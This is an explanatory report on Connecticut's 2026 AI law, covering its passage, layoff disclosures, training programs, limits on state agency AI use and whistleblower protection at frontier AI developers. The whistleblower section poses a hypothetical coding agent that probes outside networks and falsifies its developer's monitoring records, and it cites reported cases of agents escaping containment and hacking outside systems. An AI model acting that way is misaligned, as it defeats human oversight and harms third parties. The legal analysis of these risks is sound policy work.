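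CBIA did not get everything it wanted, and in *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026) it complained that the amended bill imposed costly obligations on employers that used AI in hiring. CT Mirror, however, reported that the bill mostly avoided new requirements for businesses. CBIA's description is closer to the text, because the Act places new duties on employers, chatbot operators and social media platforms, though its duties are lighter than those in the 2024 bill.

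Three technology trade groups opposed the bill outright at the hearing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) argued that AI policy should depend on risk. It objected to several definitions, including the one for an AI companion, and said that subjective wording would make compliance difficult. This criticism had some force, because File 338 still defined a companion as any AI model that communicated in natural language and simulated human conversation, apart from customer service systems and tools for research, efficiency or technical help. A chatbot could have qualified without remembering anything about its user. The final definition requires the ability to sustain a relationship across interactions, so the amendments fixed at least part of the problem.

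NetChoice called several standards in the bill unconstitutionally vague and argued that restricting access by age raised First Amendment problems. It also said the bill would add to a patchwork of state AI laws. Representative Nick Menapace, a supporter, told the committee that the bill was consistent with work in New York and Vermont. This only partly answers the patchwork objection, because states with similar aims can still require companies to follow different definitions and provide different notices.

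The third group, Chamber of Progress, feared that the protections for minors would encourage companies to collect data to verify users' ages. Digital rights groups made a similar objection to Lamont's social media proposal. A platform cannot treat minors differently unless it knows which users are minors, so it might have to check adults' ages too. The state would then be encouraging more data collection while trying to strengthen privacy. Some parents and technology policy groups also thought these decisions belonged to families.

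Supporters responded by pointing to harm that chatbots and social media had already done. Senator Saud Anwar told the Senate about a teenage boy who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. Senate Democrats had cited similar cases in March, along with a murder-suicide in Greenwich linked to chatbot use. These cases strongly support safety rules for companion chatbots, but they do not resolve the objection that applying such rules to everyone would reduce privacy.

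### Unions and child advocates

Most of the unions that testified thought the bill was a good start but too weak. Ed Hawthorne, the president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, wanted employers to assess a tool's impact before using it and to provide meaningful human review of every AI decision. He also wanted workers to be able to sue under the law themselves, rather than depend on the Attorney General to take up their cases. Several unions asked the legislature to make AI a mandatory subject of collective bargaining for public employers.

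On the employers' side, the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association argued that the rules should apply only to decisions that no person oversaw, that there were no clear standards for testing a tool for bias, and that companies acting in good faith should have time to correct violations. The Act does allow time to correct violations of the employment rules. The unions got notices to workers and the disclosure about AI in layoff notices, but not the right to sue, and they lost the protection for state employees' contracts. Their one clear success was the end of the safe harbor program, which the service workers' union SEIU 32BJ had criticized as a loophole, though the department's lack of money may have mattered as much.

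Connecticut Voices for Children, a research and advocacy group, praised the bill as a landmark but also wanted a private right of action. The bill barred operators from offering minors a companion if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion could, for example, encourage self-harm. The group worried that a company might escape liability by arguing that it could not have foreseen what its chatbot would say. It also considered the bill's threshold for "catastrophic risk" extremely high. In the committee's versions, a risk counted only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. The group proposed adding lower tiers of risk modeled on the European Union's AI Act.

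Some of the objections from child advocates, unions and technology companies were about the same feature of the bill, its general standards. NetChoice thought these were too vague to follow, while the advocates thought that terms such as "reasonable person" and "reasonably foreseeable" were too easy to evade. Courts routinely apply both terms in negligence cases, so they are workable, but how they apply to chatbots will be uncertain until the Attorney General brings some cases.

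### The votes and the signing

The Senate debated the bill for hours on April 21. For most of the first hour, Senator Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican senator on the General Law Committee, asked Maroney to explain the new text. Cicarella supported the bill and said it would do more good than harm. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 4, the same margin as Maroney's 2025 bill.

CT Mirror quoted four Republican critics but did not report how each of them voted, so they may not be the four who voted no. Stephen Harding, the minority leader, thought AI was changing too fast for a small state to regulate and that Congress should do it. Tony Hwang feared the bill would hinder business innovation. Henri Martin would have preferred a simpler bill.

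Rob Sampson objected that he had only just received the bill and that it was the third or fourth complete replacement in about 24 hours. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history shows three replacements, and the fiscal note on the first was already a week old. But Sampson was right that senators had little time, since the fiscal note on the version they adopted is dated the day of the vote. The social media rules were new to the bill that day, although the committee had held a hearing on Lamont's version of them in February.

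House members had ten days to read the same text. On May 1 they debated it for three hours, beginning with a long exchange between Representatives Gary Turco, a Democrat, and David Rutigliano, a Republican, and passed it 131 to 17. Several Republicans said that the changes had addressed many of their worries about small businesses, and Rutigliano said that the bill was not overbearing. Joe Hoxha, another Republican, did not want to wait for the federal government, regulators or the market to protect young people.

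Among the remaining critics in the House, Tina Courpas wanted Connecticut to be able to compete with other states for companies. Bill Buckbee doubted that a state could do much to regulate the internet and said the effort to protect children felt "more like theater". Nobody could test Buckbee's prediction in 2026, because the rules for companions and social media had not yet started. CT Mirror did not say how these critics voted either.

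The House made no changes, so the bill did not have to return to the Senate. It became Public Act 26-15 on May 11 and reached Lamont on May 14. The Act and the legislature's official history both give the date of approval as May 27, 2026, although some law firms say that he signed it on May 29.

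## Layoff notices, training and the state's own use of AI, from July 2026

Since October 1, 2026, section 26 of the Act has required an employer that files a WARN notice in Connecticut to tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI "or another technological change". The section does not restrict layoffs or require notice of layoffs that the federal WARN law does not cover.

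### Which layoffs the rule covers

According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page, the federal law applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers. They must give 60 days' notice if, within a 30-day period, they do any of the following:

- close a facility or an operating unit, so that at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs;
- lay off 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least 33% of the workforce at a single site;
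- lay off 500 or more full-time workers at a single site.

Several smaller layoffs within 90 days can also add up to one that requires notice, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes.

Many layoffs fall below these thresholds. Suppose an insurer has 300 full-time workers at one office and dismisses 80 of them because software now does their work. That is 27% of the office, so the insurer owes no notice or disclosure unless the 80 made up an operating unit that it closed. If it dismissed 100, it would owe both. The rule also doesn't apply when employers stop hiring for jobs that software can do.

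### What employers must disclose

Connecticut employers give WARN notice by sending the department's Rapid Response Unit a letter on company letterhead with the site's address, the dates, the number of affected workers and the people to contact. In late November 2026, almost two months after section 26 took effect, the department's instructions still listed only those items and did not mention AI. An older version of the instructions page, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)*, had the same list in November 2025.

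Section 26 leaves the "form and manner" of the disclosure to the Labor Commissioner, but the department does not appear to have published a form. An employer can comply by adding a sentence to its letter. An employer that omits the disclosure could argue that the commissioner never told employers how to make it. In written testimony, *March 4, 2026 General Law Committee, SB 5*, Commissioner Danté Bartolomeo (2026) asked for further talks to make sure that the layoff rule would not add to the department's expenses.

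The enacted text requires the employer to disclose the information about AI to the department, but not to include it in the WARN notice, although the law firm Paul Hastings tells clients that the notice must include it. Under federal law, the notice also goes to the workers or their union and to the town's chief elected official. An employer that writes to the department separately therefore does not have to tell its workers that AI had anything to do with their dismissal.

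The Act does not define "related to" either. Emily Scace (2026), an editor at the human resources publisher Brightmine, described the rule as covering layoffs that are "the result of" AI or another technological change, which is narrower. If a company dismisses 60 support staff after a chatbot takes over their calls, the layoffs fit both descriptions. If it dismisses them to pay for AI software it has not yet installed, the layoffs may be related to AI but are not the result of using it.

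"Another technological change" is just as open to interpretation. It could include a new packaging machine, so a "yes" alone would not tell the department whether AI was involved. It is also unclear whether the employer itself must have made the change. A publisher that loses readers to chatbots, for example, is affected by a technological change even if it doesn't use AI itself. Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, advises employers to examine the reasons for their layoffs while they wait for further guidance.

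### New York and California

Since 2025, New York's labor department has required businesses to disclose in the state's WARN process whether layoffs are related to AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, Newsweek, December 3, 2026) reported that no company cited AI in a notice in the year after the change. Giella concluded that either AI was not driving layoffs or employers were not reporting the reason accurately. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Newsweek that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

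Connecticut's rule is mandatory, but it has no penalty clause and, so far, no guidance. It may still produce a few more positive answers than New York's, because an employer can report "another technological change" without saying that AI replaced anyone.

California's Senate Bill 951 is more demanding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that employers must make additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The bill did not change the size of layoff that the state's WARN law covers, its 60-day notice period or its penalties.

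Giella reports that California employers will have to notify the workers themselves. The state's Employment Development Department will also publish a quarterly summary of jobs displaced by technology and study how AI affects hiring and the workplace. Connecticut's section 26 does not require the Labor Department to count or publish the answers it receives. But California's rule depends on whether AI caused the layoff, which is harder to establish than whether the two are related. An employer with several reasons for a layoff may find it easier not to mention AI.

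### Whether employers' reports can measure job losses from AI

New York's total of zero is hard to reconcile with what companies have announced. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies job cuts, counted 142,393 cuts that employers had attributed to AI in 2026 by the end of November. That was 21% of all cuts, and 2.6 times the 54,694 attributed to AI by the same point in 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that AI was "back in a big way" in November after three quiet months, and that insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing it. Insurance is one of Connecticut's main industries, so some of these cuts may show up in the state's notices.

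Both figures depend on what employers choose to say to different audiences. Companies announcing layoffs to investors have a reason to exaggerate the role of AI, because replacing workers with software sounds efficient, while cutting jobs after weak sales or too much hiring sounds like bad management. When they write to a labor department, they have a reason to leave AI out, because admitting to it could anger the remaining staff, their union and local politicians, and the company gains nothing from it.

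Employers can also explain layoffs in terms too general to check. WLAD's *Two Connecticut Companies Announce More Than 200 Job Cuts*, a local radio report, gives two examples. The bicycle maker Cannondale attributed the closure of its Wilton office, with 143 positions, to a global restructuring. S&S Worldwide, which sells arts and crafts supplies, attributed 70 job cuts in Colchester to "business circumstances," a phrase that would fit almost any cause. Nothing suggests that AI was behind either decision.

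Some employers will not know whether a layoff is related to AI. If a company buys AI tools, loses a large client and moves some work abroad in the same year, its managers may be unable to say which of these led to a particular person's layoff. Even an accurate yes-or-no answer would not give the number of jobs lost to AI. If a company closes an office of 200 people and software has replaced 20 of them, it would answer "yes" for the whole layoff.

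Connecticut's disclosures will therefore be a poor measure of job losses from AI. A "yes" will be fairly credible and much more informative than a "no", since employers have little reason to volunteer it. Researchers could use the "yes" answers to find companies worth studying.

A bill in Congress would require more information. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. The Senate bill would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the U.S. Department of Labor for a public report. Representative Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, said the legislation would also provide data on hiring and retraining. Unlike layoff notices, hiring data could reveal jobs that employers never filled, but employers would still supply the figures.

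### The University of Connecticut's workforce study

The Act assigns the broader question of how AI affects jobs to the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut. An earlier version of the bill would have required the Labor Department to set up an AI workforce research hub. Bartolomeo told legislators that the department lacked the staff and expertise, would need to hire an economist and a research analyst, and could not use federal grants to pay for the work.

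Under section 29, the institute must assess the available methods of tracking AI-related layoffs and the data state agencies already collect that could help. It must also examine the possible effects on entry-level jobs, women and groups underrepresented in the workforce, and plan for several scenarios in which employers adopt AI to different degrees. Its report must recommend what further data the state should collect, how often to publish the results, and how to change training programs and other policies.

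This could correct some of the weaknesses of section 26, because the institute can recommend better questions to ask employers, or sources that do not depend on employers. But it has little time, since the report is due on January 1, 2027, seven months after Governor Lamont approved the Act and three months after the layoff disclosures began. It is unclear how far the work had progressed by early December 2026.

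### The Connecticut AI Academy

By December 31, 2026, the Board of Regents for Higher Education must establish the Connecticut AI Academy on behalf of Charter Oak State College, the state's public online college. The academy will offer online courses on AI and its responsible use, and award certificates and badges to people who complete them. Section 17 requires courses for several groups:

- people aged 13 to 20;
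- small businesses and nonprofit organizations that want to use AI in marketing and management;
- schoolteachers and administrators;
- workers who need to improve their AI skills.

The academy must also develop courses that the Labor Department and regional workforce boards can add to their training programs. Bartolomeo had asked the committee to remove the department from this clause because the department does not train anyone directly, but the legislature left it in.

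Several other sections aim to publicize the academy's courses. From October 1, 2026, three months before the academy has to exist, the Treasurer must try to inform the parents of children in the Connecticut Baby Bond Trust, a state investment fund for children from low-income families. From January 1, 2027, the Secretary of the State must tell small businesses about the courses, the Department of Housing must work with housing providers to inform residents, and home-visiting programs for parents of young children must also provide information.

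The Labor Department has the hardest of these jobs. From January 1, it must tell everyone who claims unemployment compensation about the academy. Bartolomeo supported the idea but warned that the department would have to pay staff and a vendor to change its online claims system, and that the governor's proposed budget did not cover the cost. Other changes to the system were already waiting. The legislature kept the starting date and did not limit the department's duty to what it can do "within available appropriations", a limit it included for the Treasurer, the Secretary of the State and the Department of Housing.

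The Act also promotes AI education outside the academy. Since July 1, 2026, the required computer science instruction in public schools has included AI, and teacher training programs may cover the responsible use of new technologies. The Office of Higher Education must work with an alliance of colleges to hold a yearly research symposium, quarterly meetings on the skills employers need, and a yearly competition to solve state agencies' problems with AI. By July 1, 2027, an advisory committee in the economic development department must help colleges and other training providers develop AI programs, including some on writing instructions for AI systems.

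Much of Connecticut's reported training activity in 2026 is separate from the Act. In June the state was among the first to join RAISE US, a group that started with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, according to *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs amid AI boom* (Associated Press, 2026). *CT redoubles efforts to equip workforce for AI economy* (Lockhart, 2026) described the state's training plans in July and noted that workers were worried about AI. In late October, state leaders promoted the Tech Talent Accelerator, which helps colleges and businesses form partnerships, according to *CT leaders tout efforts to train workforce in AI* (Lockhart, 2026). It is not clear whether the academy had opened by early December, when the regents still had several weeks left.

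### The inventory of state AI systems

Connecticut has required a yearly inventory of its agencies' AI systems since Public Act 23-16 of 2023. Section 37 of the CART Act adds three items for each system: the date of its last impact assessment, whether it has access to information that identifies residents, and its known risks to residents, communities and state employees. The Department of Administrative Services must complete the first expanded inventory by December 31, 2026 and publish it on the state's open data portal.

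The entry on known risks could be the most useful addition, but the department must provide the information only "to the extent practicable based on available data". It can presumably leave that entry blank if an agency has never studied a system's risks.

### Limits on agencies' use of AI

Since October 1, 2026, Section 38 has barred agencies from using AI in delivering public assistance benefits unless the use complies with policies set by the Office of Policy and Management and the Department of Administrative Services. The same condition applies to any function that will have a material impact on people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare. The condition also binds contractors and others acting for an agency.

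This is a conditional permission rather than a ban, and the protection it gives depends on the policies, whose contents Section 38 does not specify. The two departments could require a caseworker to review every decision to end someone's benefits, or let software make those decisions alone.

Section 38 requires an agency authorized to acquire an AI system to complete an impact assessment, send it to the Commissioner of Administrative Services and post it on the agency's website at least 60 days before using the system. An agency that posted an assessment on October 1, the day the section took effect, could have started using the system on November 30. The agency may redact information that identifies individuals, but the section has no similar exception for a vendor's trade secrets.

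Publishing the assessment in advance lets residents, journalists and advocacy groups find problems before a system affects anyone. But the agency does not have to invite or answer comments, and section 38 sets no penalty for missing the deadline. The duty to complete an assessment arises when an agency buys or otherwise acquires a system. An agency that builds its own software, or that acquired a system before October 2026, may not have to publish anything under this section, although the limits on use would still apply.

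The definition in section 38 also excludes cybersecurity tools, data analytics tools and systems "where artificial intelligence is incidental and not determinative", but it is unclear whether the quoted words apply to all three items or only to systems. Suppose an agency uses software to flag food aid applications that might be fraudulent. If the words apply only to systems, the agency could call the software a data analytics tool and avoid section 38. If they apply to all three, the software is exempt only when AI plays a minor part. The second reading fits the section's purpose better, because the first would exempt many of the programs most likely to affect people's benefits.

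The inventory has no such exclusion and uses its own definition of AI, so the fraud software could appear on the public list of AI systems even if the agency never had to publish an assessment of it.

### The working group

Section 18 creates a working group to recommend further AI policy and draft legislation by February 1, 2027. Its 16 voting members must have relevant experience or qualifications. Legislative leaders and senior members of two committees appoint 14 of them, and the governor appoints the other two.

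| Background required by the Act | Voting seats |
|---|---|
| Companies or trade associations that represent the developers or users of AI, or a related industry | 6 |
| Small businesses | 2 |
| Labor organizations | 2 |
| Academics in technology or public policy | 2 |
| Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering | 2 |
| No particular group | 2 |

Business representatives therefore hold at least half the votes. The Act does not reserve a seat for consumer, privacy or civil rights groups, though the chairs of the General Law Committee could appoint people from such groups to the two open seats. Another 13 members, including the Attorney General and the Commissioner of Administrative Services or their designees, take part without voting. The group can act with half its voting members present, so five votes could approve a recommendation.

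The group's most ambitious task is to propose legislation on the use of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other products. Senator Maroney had removed rules for such models from his 2025 bill to win votes. The definition in section 18 excludes models used for research and development before their release, so this task does not cover them. The group could still address them, because it may propose other AI legislation after reviewing other states' laws.

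The rest of its agenda is broad for a temporary body. It must propose a law requiring social media platforms to signal when they display AI-made content, and develop proposals for a special court for technology disputes. It must also recommend who should be liable when an AI agent acts for a small business, and whether Connecticut should have a permanent AI advisory council. Its other subjects include trade secrets, internet access and the effects of AI on state employees.

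The appointments were due by July 31, 2026 and the first meeting by August 31. It is unconfirmed whether the group had met by early December. If it first met on August 31, it would have had only five months to finish its report. The group dissolves when it submits the report or on February 1, 2027, whichever is later.

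## Whistleblower protection at developers of the largest AI models, from October 2026

Section 2 of the Act applies to the few companies that train the largest AI models. Since October 1, 2026, these companies may not have policies or contracts that let them punish employees for certain reports, and they must inform their safety staff of their rights. The section does not limit what the companies may build or release. The General Law Committee explained that the largest models could help people who intend to cause catastrophic damage, and that employees who see danger should be able to report it without fear.

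### Which companies and which employees

As enacted, Section 2 applies to any frontier developer "doing business in the state". California's law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Connecticut's also covers companies that only intend to train one, so it could bind a startup before its first large training run.

Vahid Behzadan of the Connecticut AI Alliance, a consortium of 21 colleges and universities and their partners, asked the committee to ensure that the definition did not cover academic researchers or small startups. The Act has no exemption for either, but the computing threshold probably excludes nearly all of them, because few could afford a training run of that size.

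The section protects every employee of a frontier developer who reports a suspected violation of law to a public body or takes part in an official investigation. It borrows this rule from section 31-51m of the general statutes, the state's general whistleblower law. "Covered employees" have wider protection, because they may also report dangers that break no law. An employee is covered if the job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of at least one of these events:

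- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) without permission, causing death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in a way that meets three further conditions.

An engineer who discovers the same danger but has no safety duties is not a covered employee. Outside contractors who test models probably have no protection, since the general law covers only employees and a Connecticut court has held that it does not protect an independent contractor. California's law has the same narrow definition of a covered employee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments to that law for reducing the number of people who qualify.

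### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A risk counts as catastrophic if it is both material and foreseeable, and if it is the risk of a frontier model playing a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property damage or loss above $1 billion. In that incident, the model must either give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

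The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and risks from combining a model with other software if the model did not materially increase them. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Because of the exclusion for federal activity, an employee worried about a lawful military use of a model could not call it a catastrophic risk under the Act. This undercuts one argument supporters made for the section. Rock Vitale, the entrepreneur who testified for the bill, said the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon showed the need for strong whistleblower protections.

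The committee's April 2 version had a broader definition that, according to the Office of Legislative Research, also covered incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. As Morrison Foerster points out, the California and New York laws include such incidents and the final Act does not. Suppose an AI agent with authorized access to a power company's systems ignores an order to stop and cuts off electricity to a hospital district, and more than 50 people die. California's definition covers the risk of such an incident because the agent evaded control. In Connecticut the incident would have to fit another category, most likely a cyberattack. That term includes access beyond what was authorized, so ignoring the order might be enough, but a developer could argue that the agent used only the access it had been granted.

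The legislature also narrowed the definition of "cyberattack". The April version included malicious acts to collect information. Under the final text, the model must access a system without authorization or beyond its authorization, and must also impair the integrity or availability of data or a system. A model that only copies secret files would have to qualify under theft instead.

The meaning of "frontier model" is also uncertain, because the definition uses the term but the Act never explains it. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* notes that Connecticut put the computing threshold into the definition of the developer, while California has a separate definition of the model. A court would probably apply the same threshold to the model, so a report about a developer's smaller models might not qualify.

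### What the developers must do

Section 2 prohibits a frontier developer from making or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation, but it does not expressly prohibit retaliation itself. A company that dismissed a researcher for making a report, without any policy allowing it, could argue that it had not broken the section. The Attorney General could answer that punishing someone for a report amounts to enforcing an unwritten policy. This is the better reading, because otherwise a company could retaliate and still comply by not putting the policy in writing. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to check their employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements for terms that could penalize such reports.

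Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can post a notice in its workplaces, give the same notice to new covered employees and send it periodically to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and obtain an acknowledgment. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised California's similar rule, arguing that employees need reminders of their rights.

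By January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must have an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give anyone who makes a report "reasonable updates" on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and updates with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

To update an anonymous whistleblower, a developer needs a system such as a web portal with case numbers. Even then, the details of a report may reveal who wrote it if the safety team is small.

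The April version would have required the company to investigate each report, immediately eliminate any danger it confirmed, and send monthly updates. The final text mentions an investigation but does not require one. Some summaries still describe the older duties. Holland & Knight (2026) lists the duties to investigate and act immediately, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions monthly reports.

### An example: a model that deceives its developer

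Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer reviews the ordinary work of an AI agent that writes code for the company. She finds that the agent probed other companies' networks for weaknesses and falsified the records that the company's monitoring software reads.

She is a covered employee if her job includes assessing the risk of such deception. The Act counts deception only if it subverts the developer's control or monitoring, demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The falsified records meet the first condition, and the probing is evidence for the second. The third is met because the agent was doing ordinary work, not a test she had set up to tempt it into lying. She does not have to prove that this incident meets the conditions, because they describe the risk she is responsible for assessing. She would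 still be a covered employee if the incident turned out to be a harmless bug.

Her report has to meet a different standard. She needs reasonable cause to believe that an activity of the developer has created a specific, substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Continuing to run the agent with internet access could be such an activity, though the agent's deception itself is not. She must also connect the danger to a listed kind of incident, such as an autonomous cyberattack that could cause more than $1 billion in damage. She would struggle to do that if the agent had falsified records only to hide that it had skipped some software tests.

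She could tell her manager at once or, from January 1, report anonymously through the company's process. Anyone in her position who believes in good faith that the danger exists can use the process, but protection from discipline requires reasonable cause. If her report was honest but far-fetched and the company identified her, she might therefore not be protected.

Going to the authorities is harder. California's law lets covered employees report to the state's Attorney General and federal authorities, among others, but section 2 has no such list. The general whistleblower law clearly protects reports to Connecticut and federal agencies, but only about suspected violations of law, and no section of the Act prohibits running a deceptive model. California requires developers to report this kind of deception to the state, so hiding it would violate California's law. Section 31-51m in the Connecticut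 General Assembly's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023) refers to "any state or federal law". She could argue that this protects her if she tells a Connecticut agency about a breach of California's law, though a court might decide that "state" means only Connecticut.

### Whether the penalties can deter

The maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation is trivial for a large frontier developer, which takes in at least that much about every minute. Even if a court treated a missing notice as a separate violation for each of 200 covered employees, the penalties would total at most $200,000. Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026) calls the penalty "modest".

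Injunctions are a more serious threat. A court could order a company to withdraw a policy, set up a reporting process, or perhaps reinstate a dismissed researcher. The order would stay in force during an appeal. If the state wins, it also recovers its investigation costs and attorneys' fees. These remedies should be enough to deter illegal contracts and missing notices, which are easy to prove. They are less likely to deter a company from dismissing a researcher and blaming her performance, especially since the Attorney General may never hear about the dismissal.

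Section 2 does not give employees their own right to sue. Under the general law, an employee can sue within 90 days for reinstatement, back pay and lost benefits, but only after reporting a suspected violation to a public body or taking part in an official investigation. If the employer offers a legitimate reason for the dismissal, the employee must produce evidence that it is a pretext.

California's law is much more favorable to employees. Once an employee there shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. A researcher in Connecticut who reported only to her manager might bring an ordinary suit for wrongful discharge. Connecticut courts reject such suits when section 31-51m already provides a remedy, but it would not provide one in her case.

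### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Connecticut took section 2 largely from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. Besides protecting whistleblowers, that law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure model weights and respond to incidents. They must also publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model and send California regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which are roughly the four kinds of event listed in Connecticut's definition of a covered employee.

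New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties but does not protect whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts included such protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Polk (2026), large developers must also file a statement of ownership with the state's financial regulator and help pay for its oversight.

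| | Connecticut, section 2 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | October 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | No | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Updates on anonymous reports | "Reasonable" | Monthly | Not required |
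| Employees may sue under the law | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1,000 | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties are not quite comparable, because California's $1 million penalty applies to breaches of the framework and reporting duties, while its whistleblower rules are enforced mainly through employee lawsuits.

California may soon go further. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The subjects include mandatory outside checks, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The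 Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory standards on November 18.

### Should Connecticut have copied the rest?

The best argument for leaving safety frameworks out of the act is that requiring them would have added costs and given Connecticut little new information. California already requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks, and people in Connecticut can read them online.

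Incident reporting has also missed important events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Most types of incident on California's list must involve actual death, injury or other harm, whereas a whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is a serious danger. An employee could therefore have grounds to report an event that the company does not have to report.

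The case for copying more of SB 53 is that Connecticut cannot learn much from whistleblowers alone. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve colleagues argue that governments should require developers to disclose evidence about risks and should be able to verify it, so that later laws are based on better information. Under section 2, Connecticut receives no evidence unless an employee decides to come forward. It also cannot count on seeing the incident reports sent to California, which are exempt from that state's public records law. Connecticut also depends on other states' laws, which those states could weaken or federal action could displace.

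Connecticut lost little by omitting the frameworks, but it could have asked developers for a copy of each incident report they send to California. Sending the copies would have taken almost no effort, and the Attorney General could have compared them with employees' accounts.

The business association CBIA thought even section 2 went too far. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, it objected to adding special rules for AI to the state's existing employee protections and described its work with lawmakers to limit the scope of those rules. Section 2 and the existing protections overlap somewhat for reports of illegal conduct. But section 31-51m does not protect an employee who warns a manager about a danger that is legal, and section 2 mainly adds protection for such warnings.

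### Who is within reach

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer AI products throughout the United States, so they almost certainly do business in Connecticut. It is unclear whether any of them has covered employees who work there. If the section protected only people working in Connecticut, it might apply to very few.

The text does not contain that limit. The April version required notices in workplaces "in the state", according to the Office of Legislative Research, but the final version refers to "any workplace" the developer maintains. Read literally, that includes an office in San Francisco. A developer would reply that Connecticut cannot regulate employment in California, and courts often presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. The question matters less for employees in California, because SB 53 already gives them stronger rights.

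It is unconfirmed whether anyone had used section 2 by early December 2026. Reports inside a company may never become public, and the Act does not require the Attorney General to publish a count. Beginning in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymized information each year about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed.

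## Origin data in AI-made media and notices to AI subscribers, from October 2026

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has had two new consumer protection rules for AI systems with more than one million monthly users. Section 15 of the Act requires the companies behind these systems to put provenance data in the images, audio and video that the systems make. Section 46 of Public Act 26-100, which replaced section 1 of the Act, requires the companies to tell subscribers about a plan's limits before charging for it.

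### What section 15 requires

Section 15, as enacted, applies to anyone, except a government agency, who produces a generative AI system that the public can use for personal purposes and that meets the threshold of one million monthly users. Those users do not have to be in Connecticut. The section has no rule for a service whose monthly total moves above and below the threshold.

When such a system creates or materially alters an image, recording or video, the provider must include provenance data that let a consumer assess whether the system did so. The provider must also make the data difficult to tamper with, remove or separate from the content. Both duties apply only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable", so a provider can cite cost as well as technical difficulty. Davis Wright Tremaine says providers must include the data where technically feasible, which would be a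 stricter test.

The definition of a generative AI system covers only technology that generates images, audio or video, so it excludes text-only services. If a chatbot also generates images, only the images need provenance data. A fabricated news article needs none, but an AI-generated voice reading it aloud does if the voice comes from a large enough service. Separately, some chatbots must disclose that they are not human from January 2027.

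Minor edits such as changing the brightness, cropping, resizing or removing background noise do not count as material alterations if they do not significantly change the content's apparent meaning. Using AI to erase a person from a photograph would count as a material alteration. Cropping the person out might also count if it significantly changed the photograph's apparent meaning.

Section 15 also does not apply to:

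- business-to-business use, sale, licensing or distribution of a generative AI system;
- products that solely provide video games or interactive experiences, including virtual shopping;
- systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression.

The business exclusion could leave a lot of public content unmarked. An advertising agency might use the business version of a video generator to make a commercial that millions of people see. A small photo app might license its image model from a large AI company. That license is a business-to-business transaction, and the app may have too few users to be covered, so images made in the app could go unmarked even if the same model's images are marked on the AI company's website.

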